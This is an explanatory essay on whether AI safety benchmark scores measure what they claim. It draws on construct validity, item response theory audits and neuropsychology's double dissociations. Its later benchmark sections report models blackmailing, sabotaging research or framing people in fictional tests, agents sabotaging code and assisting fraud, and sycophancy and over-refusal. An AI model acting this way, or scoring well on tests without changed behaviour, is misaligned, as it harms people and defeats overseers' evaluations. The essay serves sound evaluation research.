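# Double dissociation tests of what AI safety evaluations measure

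## What must be true for a safety score to measure what it claims?

AI safety evaluations estimate how a language model will behave when someone asks it for something harmful, contested or risky. A developer runs the model on a fixed set of questions and reports a number, such as the share of harmful requests that the model declined. People who read the number usually assume that a particular process inside the model produced it. For example, they take a high refusal rate as a sign that the model recognises harm. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have long had to infer mental processes from patients' test scores. One of their main tools is the double dissociation, in which two kinds of damage each impair a task that the other spares. Researchers can now remove or replace parts of a language model's computation, so they might be able to use the same reasoning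 to work out what a safety score measures.

According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one refusal test, benchmark scores shape pre-release evaluations, procurement guidelines and model cards (documents where developers describe their models), yet people rarely audit what the scores measure.

### From a prompt to a score

A language model processes text in layers, typically several dozen. The program first splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists using information from earlier in the text and passes them to the next layer. The list of numbers at a given layer and word position is called an activation. The model uses the final layer's activation at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation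 again.

A model produces a refusal through this process, as it does any other text. If the answer begins "I can't help with that", the calculation gave those words high probabilities, but many different calculations could have done so. The developers cannot look up the reason in their design either. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

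In a safety evaluation, testers send the model a set of prompts and collect its answers, a judge (a person, a set of rules or, very often, another language model) grades each answer, and a formula turns the grades into a score. Every step involves choices, and *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares benchmarks (standard evaluations that many groups run) by their prompts, judge model, scoring and threshold. In its version of StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grades each answer from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A model that tries to help a would-be poisoner but produces vague nonsense could therefore look fairly safe even though it refused nothing.

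### Constructs and the evidence for them

Psychologists faced this problem with intelligence and personality tests. They call the attribute a score is meant to measure a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For a refusal score, the construct is a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that attribute rather than something else. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and argue that measuring something as abstract as "safety" requires strong construct validity.

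Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results.

Either condition can fail for a safety score. The first fails if models have no general tendency to refuse harmful requests, only separate habits concerning drugs, weapons, fraud and so on, because a single refusal score then has no single thing to measure. The second fails if the tendency exists but one model outscores another because its training made it more sensitive to certain words. The score then measures that sensitivity. The second condition concerns differences between models, and a refusal rate of 90% means little by itself. For a leaderboard to compare models' tendency to refuse harm, a model that scores 90% must beat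 one that scores 60% because the two differ in that tendency. A strong correlation between the score and the tendency would not establish this, just as the correlation between bathroom scale readings and people's heights does not mean that scales measure height.

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. The tester checks whether the score behaves as the network predicts. In their made-up example, test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates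 with social class or career aims, although a measure of ambition should, so the data favor anxiety over ambition.

They also showed how to put rough bounds on validity. The square of a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share. Suppose a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and that creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation (.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity, so creativity can account for at most 84%. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound. The same arithmetic would work for a refusal score and a measure of how often models refuse harmless questions, provided the tester states in advance that the construct excludes such refusals.

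Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea of expected relations into a practical check. They pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that the method itself affects the scores. A tester should therefore measure several traits by several methods. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is the absence of strong agreement between measures of different traits, especially when those measures share a method.

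Their re-analysis of 1934 data on schoolchildren shows how badly this can go. The pupils had rated one another on honesty, courtesy and other traits, and had taken a word-association test that scored the same traits. Peer-rated honesty correlated .74 with peer-rated courtesy but only .12 with honesty on the association test, slightly less than its .14 correlation with courtesy on that test. The honesty ratings apparently reflected a general good opinion of a classmate and little that was specific to honesty.

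A safety evaluation's method includes its prompt style and choice of judge, so two benchmarks may agree because they share a judge. Researchers have begun to check AI tests for problems like this, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks. These checks can discredit a bad score, but they are less useful for confirming that a score is valid, because they rely on correlations between outputs, and two different internal processes can produce the same outputs on every prompt tried so far.

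### What else could produce the score

A score's assumed mechanism is the process that a reader thinks produced it. A rival mechanism is a different internal process that would have produced the same score. Refusal, honesty and caution scores each have an obvious rival mechanism.

A refusal score is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The assumption is that the model declines because it identifies the likely consequences of a request as harmful. Another possible explanation is that it reacts to alarming words. In that case, it would refuse to help with killing someone, and might also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, uses XSTest, a collection that tests for this problem by including harmless prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Refusals on those prompts count as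 over-refusal.

Honesty scores measure how often a model's statements match what it appears to believe, meaning the information about the truth that it carries in its activations and relies on elsewhere. These scores are usually read as showing that the model consults this information and reports it. But a model could also give the answer that the questioner seems to expect. On a quiz the expected answer is normally the true one, so both processes get full marks. They give different answers when the user leans towards something false. A model that gives expected answers would then be sycophantic, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) use the term in their survey *EvalSafetyGap*, where sycophancy is agreement with a user's premises or preferences despite contrary evidence. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem in tests of people. They cite studies in which scores shifted when the instructions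 changed from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer", and they treat such shifts as a limit on what the test could measure.

Caution scores count how often a model abstains, hedges, warns or declines when a request is risky or its answer is uncertain. Readers assume that the model has judged the risk or uncertainty, but it may be giving a stock disclaimer. A model that tells every user with a medical question to see a doctor will correctly warn the person with chest pain, but will give the same warning to someone asking how long a cold lasts. An evaluation made up only of risky questions would never reveal that the model warns everyone. Cronbach and Meehl report an early example of a similar problem, in which scores on a test of reasoning from data depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question.

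More than one of these rival explanations may apply to the same model. It may both recognise harm and react to particular words, in proportions that vary with the topic.

### Two models with the same refusal rate

Suppose testers give two models, A and B, 100 harmful requests that use alarming words, and each model refuses 90. The testers then reword the same requests to remove the alarming words but keep the harmful aim. Finally, they add 100 harmless questions that contain the alarming words.

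| Prompts (100 of each) | Refusals by model A | Refusals by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful, plain wording | 86 | 31 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 4 | 77 |

The original test could not distinguish model A from model B because harm and alarming words always appeared together in its prompts. A model that refused what was harmful would get the same score as one that refused what sounded alarming, and another ten thousand prompts of the same kind would not have changed that. In the terms of the causal account, A and B differ greatly in the attribute, but the difference did not affect their scores.

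The new prompts help a lot, but they leave some doubt about both models. Model B's drop to 31 might mean that it did not understand the plainer wording, and so could hardly have recognised the harm. Its 77 refusals of harmless questions are evidence against this, but misunderstanding could still be part of the explanation. Model A looks better, but it may be responding to topics, such as chemistry at home or other people's passwords, rather than to harm. Testers could check this with a fourth set of prompts, and then a fifth, but each set can only rule out an explanation that someone has already thought of.

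### From outputs to mechanisms

Borsboom and colleagues concluded that validation research should focus on the processes that carry an attribute's effect to the test score, rather than on how the attribute relates to other attributes. These processes are hard to observe in people. One approach, which Padilla (2014) discusses in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, is to interview test-takers about how they arrived at their answers. With a language model, researchers can record every activation, and they can also change activations and see how the answer changes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists the usual interventions as swapping hidden states, patching activations and ablating components, all of which replace or delete parts of the calculation. If recognition of harm produces the refusals, removing it should lower the refusal score, and removing a reaction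 to alarming words should leave the score roughly unchanged.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that the causal account suits language models and objects to its first condition. Freiesleben argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, as opposed to showing behaviour that resembles them. A defender of the account cannot simply equate the attribute with the behaviour, since one behaviour does not generally cause another. The defender could reply that researchers can find the attribute inside the model, but Freiesleben finds this unconvincing so far because the mechanisms isolated are mostly narrow, such as those for Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Freiesleben thinks Cronbach and Meehl's network of expected relations is a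 better guide.

The objection is strong against a construct as broad as "safety", and has some force against honesty. It seems weaker against refusal, which is a fairly narrow behaviour and probably closer to Freiesleben's examples than to reasoning. Interventions can also help to show whether a single mechanism exists. If a deletion abolished refusals about weapons but left refusals about fraud untouched, that would be evidence for the patchwork and against treating the refusal score as a measure of one thing.

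The two accounts are also fairly close in practice. Cronbach and Meehl included interventions, even drastic ones, among their methods of validation. They cite the psychologist Porteus, who found that patients who had had brain operations did worse on his maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests. He argued from this that the maze test was the better measure of planfulness. Unlike Porteus, who had to work with whatever damage the surgeons had done, a researcher working on a language model can choose what to remove and restore it afterwards.

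## What have statistical audits of safety benchmarks found?

Most of the evidence on what safety scores measure comes from studies of models' answers rather than their internals. Researchers collected many models' answers to the same prompts and found that a single attribute usually could not explain the pattern of passes and failures.

### One benchmark, item by item

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, includes four sets of prompts that could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found that three of the four barely distinguish the models on the leaderboard, which pass 92 to 94% of the items on average. These three sets are saturated, although they might still separate weaker models. The fourth set, HarmBench, has a pass rate of 67%, so the researchers focused on it, using 398 items and 81 models. Of these items, 199 are direct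 harmful requests, 99 place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

Suppose a model passes most of the direct requests and few of the longer scenarios. The scenarios might measure something else, or they might measure the same thing and simply be harder. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists use to analyse exams, can help to tell these apart. It gives every test-taker an ability (here, a tendency to refuse) and every item a difficulty and a discrimination. In the basic version, the probability that a model passes an item is

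P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for an item with a discrimination of 1 and 95% for an item with a discrimination of 3. A computer estimates all these numbers together from the table of passes and failures.

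The basic version assumes that a single θ per model is enough. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes this assumption and calls θ the model's "latent safety ability". Multidimensional versions give each model several abilities, so a model can be good at refusing direct requests but bad at refusing to recite a novel.

To compare the versions, the HarmBench researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each version to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a version gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and giving every outcome a probability of 50% scores 0.693. The last column of the table converts each log-loss into a typical probability (the geometric mean).

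| Version | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, basic | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, all items equally discriminating | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities (direct, scenario, copyright) | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities (one per harm topic) | 0.255 | 77% |

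The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the case against a single ability. The version with equal discriminations is a special case of the basic version, yet it predicts much better, so having too few abilities can't be the basic version's only problem. The basic version may also have too many parameters for 81 models. The researchers compare the three-ability version with the best single-ability version (0.322), and the three-ability version predicted better in all five random splits of the data.

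Much of that advantage comes from the copyright items. Models' abilities on direct requests and on scenarios correlate at 0.785, while the copyright ability correlates with the other two at only 0.451 and 0.603. The researchers explain the lower correlations by saying that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on having memorised it. A model that never memorised the text could pass without refusing anything. When they removed the copyright items, the log-loss was 0.293 with one ability and 0.278 with two. The second ability improved predictions in every split, but it raised the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome only from about 75% to 76%. Without the copyright items, HarmBench may therefore come fairly close to measuring a single ability, at least among these models.

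The researchers also compared developers. If passing depends only on a tendency to refuse, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same estimated ability should be equally likely to pass any given item. Thirteen items failed this check, but only one failed when the researchers matched models on their ability for the relevant kind of item. Most of the developer differences apparently came from combining different behaviours into a single score. The researchers are cautious about this result because they estimated the abilities from the same items they were checking, so the estimates could have hidden real differences between the companies. They also had only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, many of them closely related. Two language models graded all the answers, and HarmBench's original grader might have produced a different pattern.

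### Do benchmarks of the same thing agree?

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to eight benchmarks and 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data to look for a few underlying dimensions that would explain the correlations between benchmarks. One dimension explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. They called the three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they are more confident that there are at least two dimensions than that there are exactly three.

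HarmBench gives credit for refusing harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless questions that look harmful. The two benchmarks lie at opposite ends of a dimension of refusal strictness, and their scores have a strong negative correlation, so models that do well on HarmBench tend to refuse harmless questions too. We would expect this if models differ mainly in how readily they refuse, and less in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

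*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found a similar pattern in a larger collection of benchmarks. Researchers ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and labelled each benchmark with the concept it claims to measure. After dropping eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems, they checked whether those with the same label ranked the models in a similar order. The capability benchmarks mostly did. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks with the same label varied widely and were often near or below zero. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks again ranked models in opposite orders.

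Some benchmarks also correlated more strongly with tests of other abilities than with tests of the property they were meant to measure. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to know. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. By contrast, OR-Bench correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any of the capability tests.

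The researchers then tested whether scoring method could explain some of the agreement. They predicted the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks using two factors, whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a score format (multiple choice, exact match or a language-model judge). Format had about twice the weight of concept, 0.275 against 0.138. When they grouped the formats into language-model judges and everything else, sharing a concept had no detectable effect. Campbell and Fiske had found the same problem in their schoolchildren's ratings.

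Two tests of bias may give different results because each is a reasonable test of a different kind of bias, so these findings don't prove that a particular benchmark is bad.

### Changing the scorer

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* separates disagreement caused by prompts from disagreement caused by scoring, which comparisons between whole benchmarks can't do. The researchers gave the prompts from five benchmarks to 13 open models and graded every answer with all five benchmarks' scorers.

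ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five benchmarks, has a scorer that marked 97% of the answers to its prompts as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer marked only about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that resembles an answer, whereas JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful detail. Across the study, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. This held for eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

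Rankings were stable at the top and bottom. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models that other developers had modified so they would not refuse requests were always among the four least safe. The order in the middle depended heavily on the test, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. Different benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud (average correlation 0.842) but much less similarly on privacy (0.290). Within a single benchmark, privacy correlated at 0.685 with the other categories. A privacy score therefore depended more on which benchmark was used than on anything the benchmarks had in common about privacy. However, the researchers matched categories by name, so the prompts under "privacy" may cover quite different situations.

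### Safety scores and general ability

A safety score might also measure how capable a model is. *Safety, or Just Capability?* examines this for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and finds that the answer depends on how the score is calculated. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks it covers, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 correlated at 0.76 with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly clears, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16.

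F1 has a worse defect here. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 real models, even though those five distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks, the small Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on AgentHarm. It ranked last at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge, correctly labelling only 4% of them as safe. Its AgentHarm score could reflect incompetence or a habit of treating everything as dangerous. Incompetence alone does not guarantee a good score, since Mistral Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on a test of graduate-level science but ranked fifteenth on AgentHarm.

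AgentHarm probably measures something real but narrower than safety. After the researchers adjusted for knowledge, its scores correlated at 0.72 with safety on a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their scores should agree. The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only 0.13, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample this size.

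Small samples are a problem throughout this line of work. The correlation between AgentHarm safety and clearing harmless records on R-Judge was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but it was 0.02 across 18 models.

### Missing definitions

Some of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks are designed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. About 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which count minor and catastrophic failures the same. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats the counts as indications of trends.

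Yu and colleagues describe the typical safety score as a proxy of a proxy. A benchmark's developers first replace an abstract idea, such as harmfulness, with a set of prompts, and then replace a model's behaviour on those prompts with a number. Each step can lose part of the idea. Yu and colleagues also criticise HarmBench for reporting one attack success rate across very different harms, which fits with the item-level results. If developers don't define "privacy", nobody can tell whether two privacy benchmarks disagree because one is faulty or because they measure different things.

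### Training on cases like the test

Correlations between models don't show how changing a model would affect its score. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) changed a model in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

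The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning brought it down to 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large brought it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The researchers consider it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

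The team then tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. These improved the test score by the same amount with 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 85 million, and the resulting model did better on the audits. Two versions of one model could therefore get about the same test score and behave differently elsewhere. In the causal account of validity, the first kind of training changed the score without changing the attribute much. The audits are imperfect too, because they cover a limited set of failures and the team used an older version for this comparison.

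Researchers keep finding new problems when they test models in new scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the original blackmail research, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Can a mixed score still rank models?

A defender of safety leaderboards can accept nearly all of this. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* acknowledges that a score built from several behaviours can still rank overall safety, and that this is sometimes enough. Doctors assess newborn babies with a similar measure, the Apgar score, which adds up five signs, including pulse and breathing, that need not correlate with one another. The total is useful because each sign matters, even if the signs don't reflect a single underlying attribute. Similarly, a company that wants to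 avoid trouble over weapons, fraud and copyright could sensibly add up a model's failures in all three.

Combining safety benchmarks into one score requires choosing weights and making sure that the parts point in the same direction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show the problem with averaging HarmBench, a similar refusal benchmark called SORRY-Bench, and OR-Bench-Hard. Scores on the three have an average correlation of −0.18, so they partly cancel out. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raises the average correlation to 0.78 and makes the average score statistically coherent, but that score is still a poor measure of safety, because it measures strictness and would put a model that refused every question at the top.

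The defence works best for large differences between models on prompts like those in the test. It is weaker for models ranked in the middle, whose order was least stable in the crossed evaluation. It also does not support the claim that a high-scoring model refuses because it recognises harm, or that it will keep refusing when the prompts change.

### Differences between models and processes within one

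The dimensions in these studies describe how models differ from one another, and may not describe how any single model works. Suppose every developer trains its models both to recognise harm and to react to alarming words, and developers who put more effort into one also put more into the other. Models that are better at recognising harm would then also react more strongly to alarming words. A factor analysis would find a single dimension, even though each model contained two processes and either could have produced a given refusal.

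Two dimensions can also appear when there is only one refusal process. If all models refused through the same process, but some were worse at following long passages and missed harmful requests buried in a scenario, direct requests and scenarios would still appear as two dimensions. The HarmBench researchers similarly caution that their own small second dimension does not by itself establish two distinct constructs. They also did not test whether a tendency to refuse causes the scores, which would require an intervention inside a model.

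## What does a double dissociation show about a mind or a brain?

Correlations between models cannot show which process inside a model produced its refusals. Neuropsychologists had the same problem with healthy people, who can read, speak and remember, and so give few clues about which of these abilities share a mechanism. Brain damage helps because it often takes away one ability and leaves another intact.

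### Teuber's proposal and two patients

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea of a double dissociation in 1955. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), a philosophical study of the method, begins with the problem Teuber wanted to solve. Lesions (areas of damage) in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, made it hard to tell things apart by sight, and Teuber wanted to know whether those areas dealt specifically with vision. Finding that the same lesions left touch intact would help, but this single dissociation might only mean that temporal damage disrupts visual tasks more easily than tactile ones. Teuber therefore also wanted to find a lesion elsewhere that impaired touch and spared vision.

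The best-known pair of patients had memory problems. In the 1960s, the dominant theory held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. One of the patients, HM, could no longer commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. His case seemed to fit the theory. On that theory, he had lost something that only long-term memory needs.

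KF, who had a severe head injury, showed the reverse pattern. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words normally. If information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory, his long-term learning should have failed too. When Elizabeth Warrington described the case to Tim Shallice, he told her it was "theoretically impossible". Psychologists moved towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

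### Why a single dissociation is not enough

*Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) explains the problem of difficulty with an analogy. Many people can walk normally but can hardly run. This doesn't show that walking and running use different parts of the body, because running demands more of the same parts, and there are presumably no patients who can run but not walk. Running and throwing, however, dissociate in both directions, since a broken leg stops someone from running but not from throwing, and a broken arm does the reverse.

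Real lesions can produce the walking-and-running pattern. In work by Karl Lashley that Teuber discussed, damage to more than 15% of a rat's cortex, wherever it occurred, disrupted the rat's ability to run a complex maze, but rats could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half of the cortex.

The invented scores below show when this explanation works and when it fails. Healthy people score about 95 out of 100 on both tasks.

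| Patient | Naming faces | Naming tools |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 45 |
| C | 55 | 92 |

Patient A's results on their own are a single dissociation. Perhaps both tasks draw on one resource, such as a general ability to retrieve names, and naming tools requires more of it. Healthy people's equal scores don't rule this out, because a task can be easy for an intact system and still be the first to suffer when the system weakens.

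Patients A and C together rule out this explanation. Suppose that both tasks depend on one resource and that losing some of it never improves a score. Patient A names faces better than patient C, so A must have more of the resource left. But C names tools better than A, so C must have more left, which contradicts the first conclusion.

Shallice pointed out in 1988 that two patients do not show a double dissociation just because each does better on a different task. Patient A names faces better than tools, and patient B names tools better than faces, but A beats B on both tasks, so A may simply have milder damage to the same resource. Damage to one resource would produce this pattern if face naming withstood moderate damage and then collapsed, while tool naming declined steadily. A double dissociation requires comparing the patients on the same task, with a different patient doing better on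 each.

### What the inference assumes

Neuropsychologists need several assumptions to infer how a normal mind is organised from a pair of patients. Alfonso Caramazza set out two of the main ones in 1986. One is that damage can weaken or delete components and the connections between them but cannot add new ones, so whatever a patient can still do comes from parts that were there before. Patients may find new ways to use those parts, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

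The other assumption is that all healthy people share one architecture. The cases of HM and KF are evidence about memory in general only if their memories worked in the same way before HM's surgery and KF's accident. Otherwise, KF might always have had an unusual route into long-term memory.

Neuropsychologists also assume that the mind has somewhat independent components and that the two tasks are well matched. Ideally, the tasks differ only in the process of interest and are about equally difficult.

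Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, states such assumptions formally to work out which architectures researchers could identify from patients' scores. He represents a theory of the normal mind as a diagram of components joined by arrows. He assumes that every patient's diagram is the normal one with some parts deleted, and that an ability fails if any path it needs is missing. He leaves out abilities that have alternative paths, because including them would only make the normal diagram harder to recover.

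Some of these assumptions are easier to satisfy with a language model. A researcher can lesion two copies of the same model, which certainly share an architecture, and compare each copy's scores with those from before the damage. Applying the result to a different model still requires assuming that the two models share an architecture. The assumption that damage only removes abilities is less secure, because a network with a part missing may compute something it didn't compute before.

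### Three wirings and what damage would do to them

Suppose a researcher gives a language model two tasks. In the recognition task, the model labels requests as harmful or harmless. In the refusal task, it receives the same requests and should decline the harmful ones and answer the rest. The table shows the expected results of damaging each part of the model in turn, for three ways the parts could be connected.

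| Wiring | Damage | Recognition task | Refusal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate routes | Recognition route | Fails | Intact |
| Two separate routes | Refusal route | Intact | Fails |
| Recognition feeds refusal | Recognition stage | Fails | Fails |
| Recognition feeds refusal | Refusal stage | Intact | Fails |
| One shared resource | Mild | Fails only if it is the harder task | Fails only if it is the harder task |
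| One shared resource | Severe | Fails | Fails |

People who take a refusal score as a sign that a model recognises harm assume that refusal depends on recognition. This assumption predicts a one-way dissociation: a researcher should be able to destroy refusal and leave recognition intact, but not destroy recognition and leave refusal intact. A damaged model that labels a request for a bomb recipe as harmful and then supplies the recipe fits that prediction, so it doesn't undermine the evaluation. It would be a serious problem for the evaluation if a model could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones but still refused the right ones. KF posed the same kind of problem for the old theory of memory.

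If recognition and refusal disappear together, this supports the evaluation only a little. Davies explains that neuropsychologists distrust such joint losses because one injury can damage two separate mechanisms that are close together. A deletion in a language model might do the same.

The refusal task needs harmless requests because, without recognition, the refusal stage might get stuck on one response. A model stuck on "refuse" would still score perfectly on a test of only harmful requests. The wording of the requests also matters. If the model also reacts to alarming words, removing recognition would eliminate its refusals of plainly worded harmful requests but leave many of its refusals of alarmingly worded ones.

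Partial damage can produce a double dissociation even in a system where one stage feeds the other. Refusal might require the model to recognise harm only roughly, while the labelling task requires it to do so precisely. A lesion that partly damaged recognition would then ruin the labels but leave most refusals in place, even though refusal depends entirely on recognition. Damage to the refusal stage would disrupt refusals and leave most labels correct. To avoid this kind of double dissociation, the researcher could use an easy labelling task and check that the recognition lesion reduces accuracy on it to chance.

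When a model recognizes harm but fails to refuse, it is also hard to tell whether the damage affected a separate refusal stage or a resource that both tasks use, because recognition could survive either kind of damage. A harder recognition task would help here too, because a model with damage only to its refusal stage should still label obscure or well-disguised harms correctly. If the damage weakened a shared resource, those labels should be among the first to become wrong.

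### Objections to the logic

According to Kadlec and van Rooij, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed in 1988 that a stronger pattern of data, the reversed association, is enough to infer at least two processes. In a reversed association, two scores rise and fall together across some patients or conditions and move in opposite directions across others. An ordinary double dissociation shows only the opposite movement, which a single process can produce if it helps one task and harms the other. The argument about patients A and C rests on the assumption that damage never improves a score, which rules out this possibility.

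This assumption often fails for safety scores, because a stricter model does better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones. Suppose a model correctly refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and correctly answers 80 of 100 harmless ones. One intervention makes it stricter, and the scores become 98 and 30. Another makes it more lenient, and they become 35 and 97. The scores cross over just as those of patients A and C do, but the researcher has changed only the model's strictness. A third intervention that lowered both scores would complete a reversed association and show that something besides strictness was at work, although that might just be the model's ability to read the requests.

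Van Orden, Pennington and Stone, whose 2001 paper is among the sceptical works Davies replies to, object instead that the method takes separate modules for granted. Researchers look for "pure" cases, patients who have lost one ability and nothing else. When a patient turns out to have other problems, researchers can add a condition that excludes the case and look for a purer one, or they can split the module in two. The lists of conditions and modules keep changing, and no patient could show that the assumption of modules was wrong.

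The charge seems too strong as a description of the whole field, since the case of one patient, KF, was strong evidence against a memory theory that was itself about components. But it is a fair warning about what can happen when researchers choose their evidence to suit the method. Someone who tries many prompts and deletions on a language model, and keeps only those that produce a clean dissociation, could find modules in almost anything.

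A double dissociation can also make a real difference look much larger than it is. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two people, one allergic to prawns and the other to peanuts. Each can eat what the other cannot, but people don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Digestion is nearly the same for both and differs only in some small chemical steps. Two tasks can also dissociate when neither has a part of its own. A blister from throwing the javelin may impair javelin throwing but not the shot put, and a blister from the shot put may do the opposite, because the two events press on slightly different parts of the same hand. Chater adds that a double dissociation can arise merely because the tasks have different back-up strategies.

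### Damaging artificial networks

Psychologists could not settle these arguments with patients, because nobody knew how the patients' brains were wired, but they could settle some of them with artificial neural networks, which are much simpler relatives of today's language models. Much of this work concerned reading. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a patient, KT, who could read every regular word and every made-up word in a test, but only 47% of irregular words such as "pint". Another patient, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. The usual explanation was that people have one route that looks up whole words and another that applies spelling rules. Theorists have also explained the same patients with modules that work in series.

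In 1989, Mark Seidenberg and Jay McClelland trained a single network on 2,897 regular and irregular words, and it learned to pronounce more than 97% of them. It was worse than people at made-up words, but later versions largely fixed this. One network could evidently do both jobs, but this left open whether damage to one network could produce both kinds of patient.

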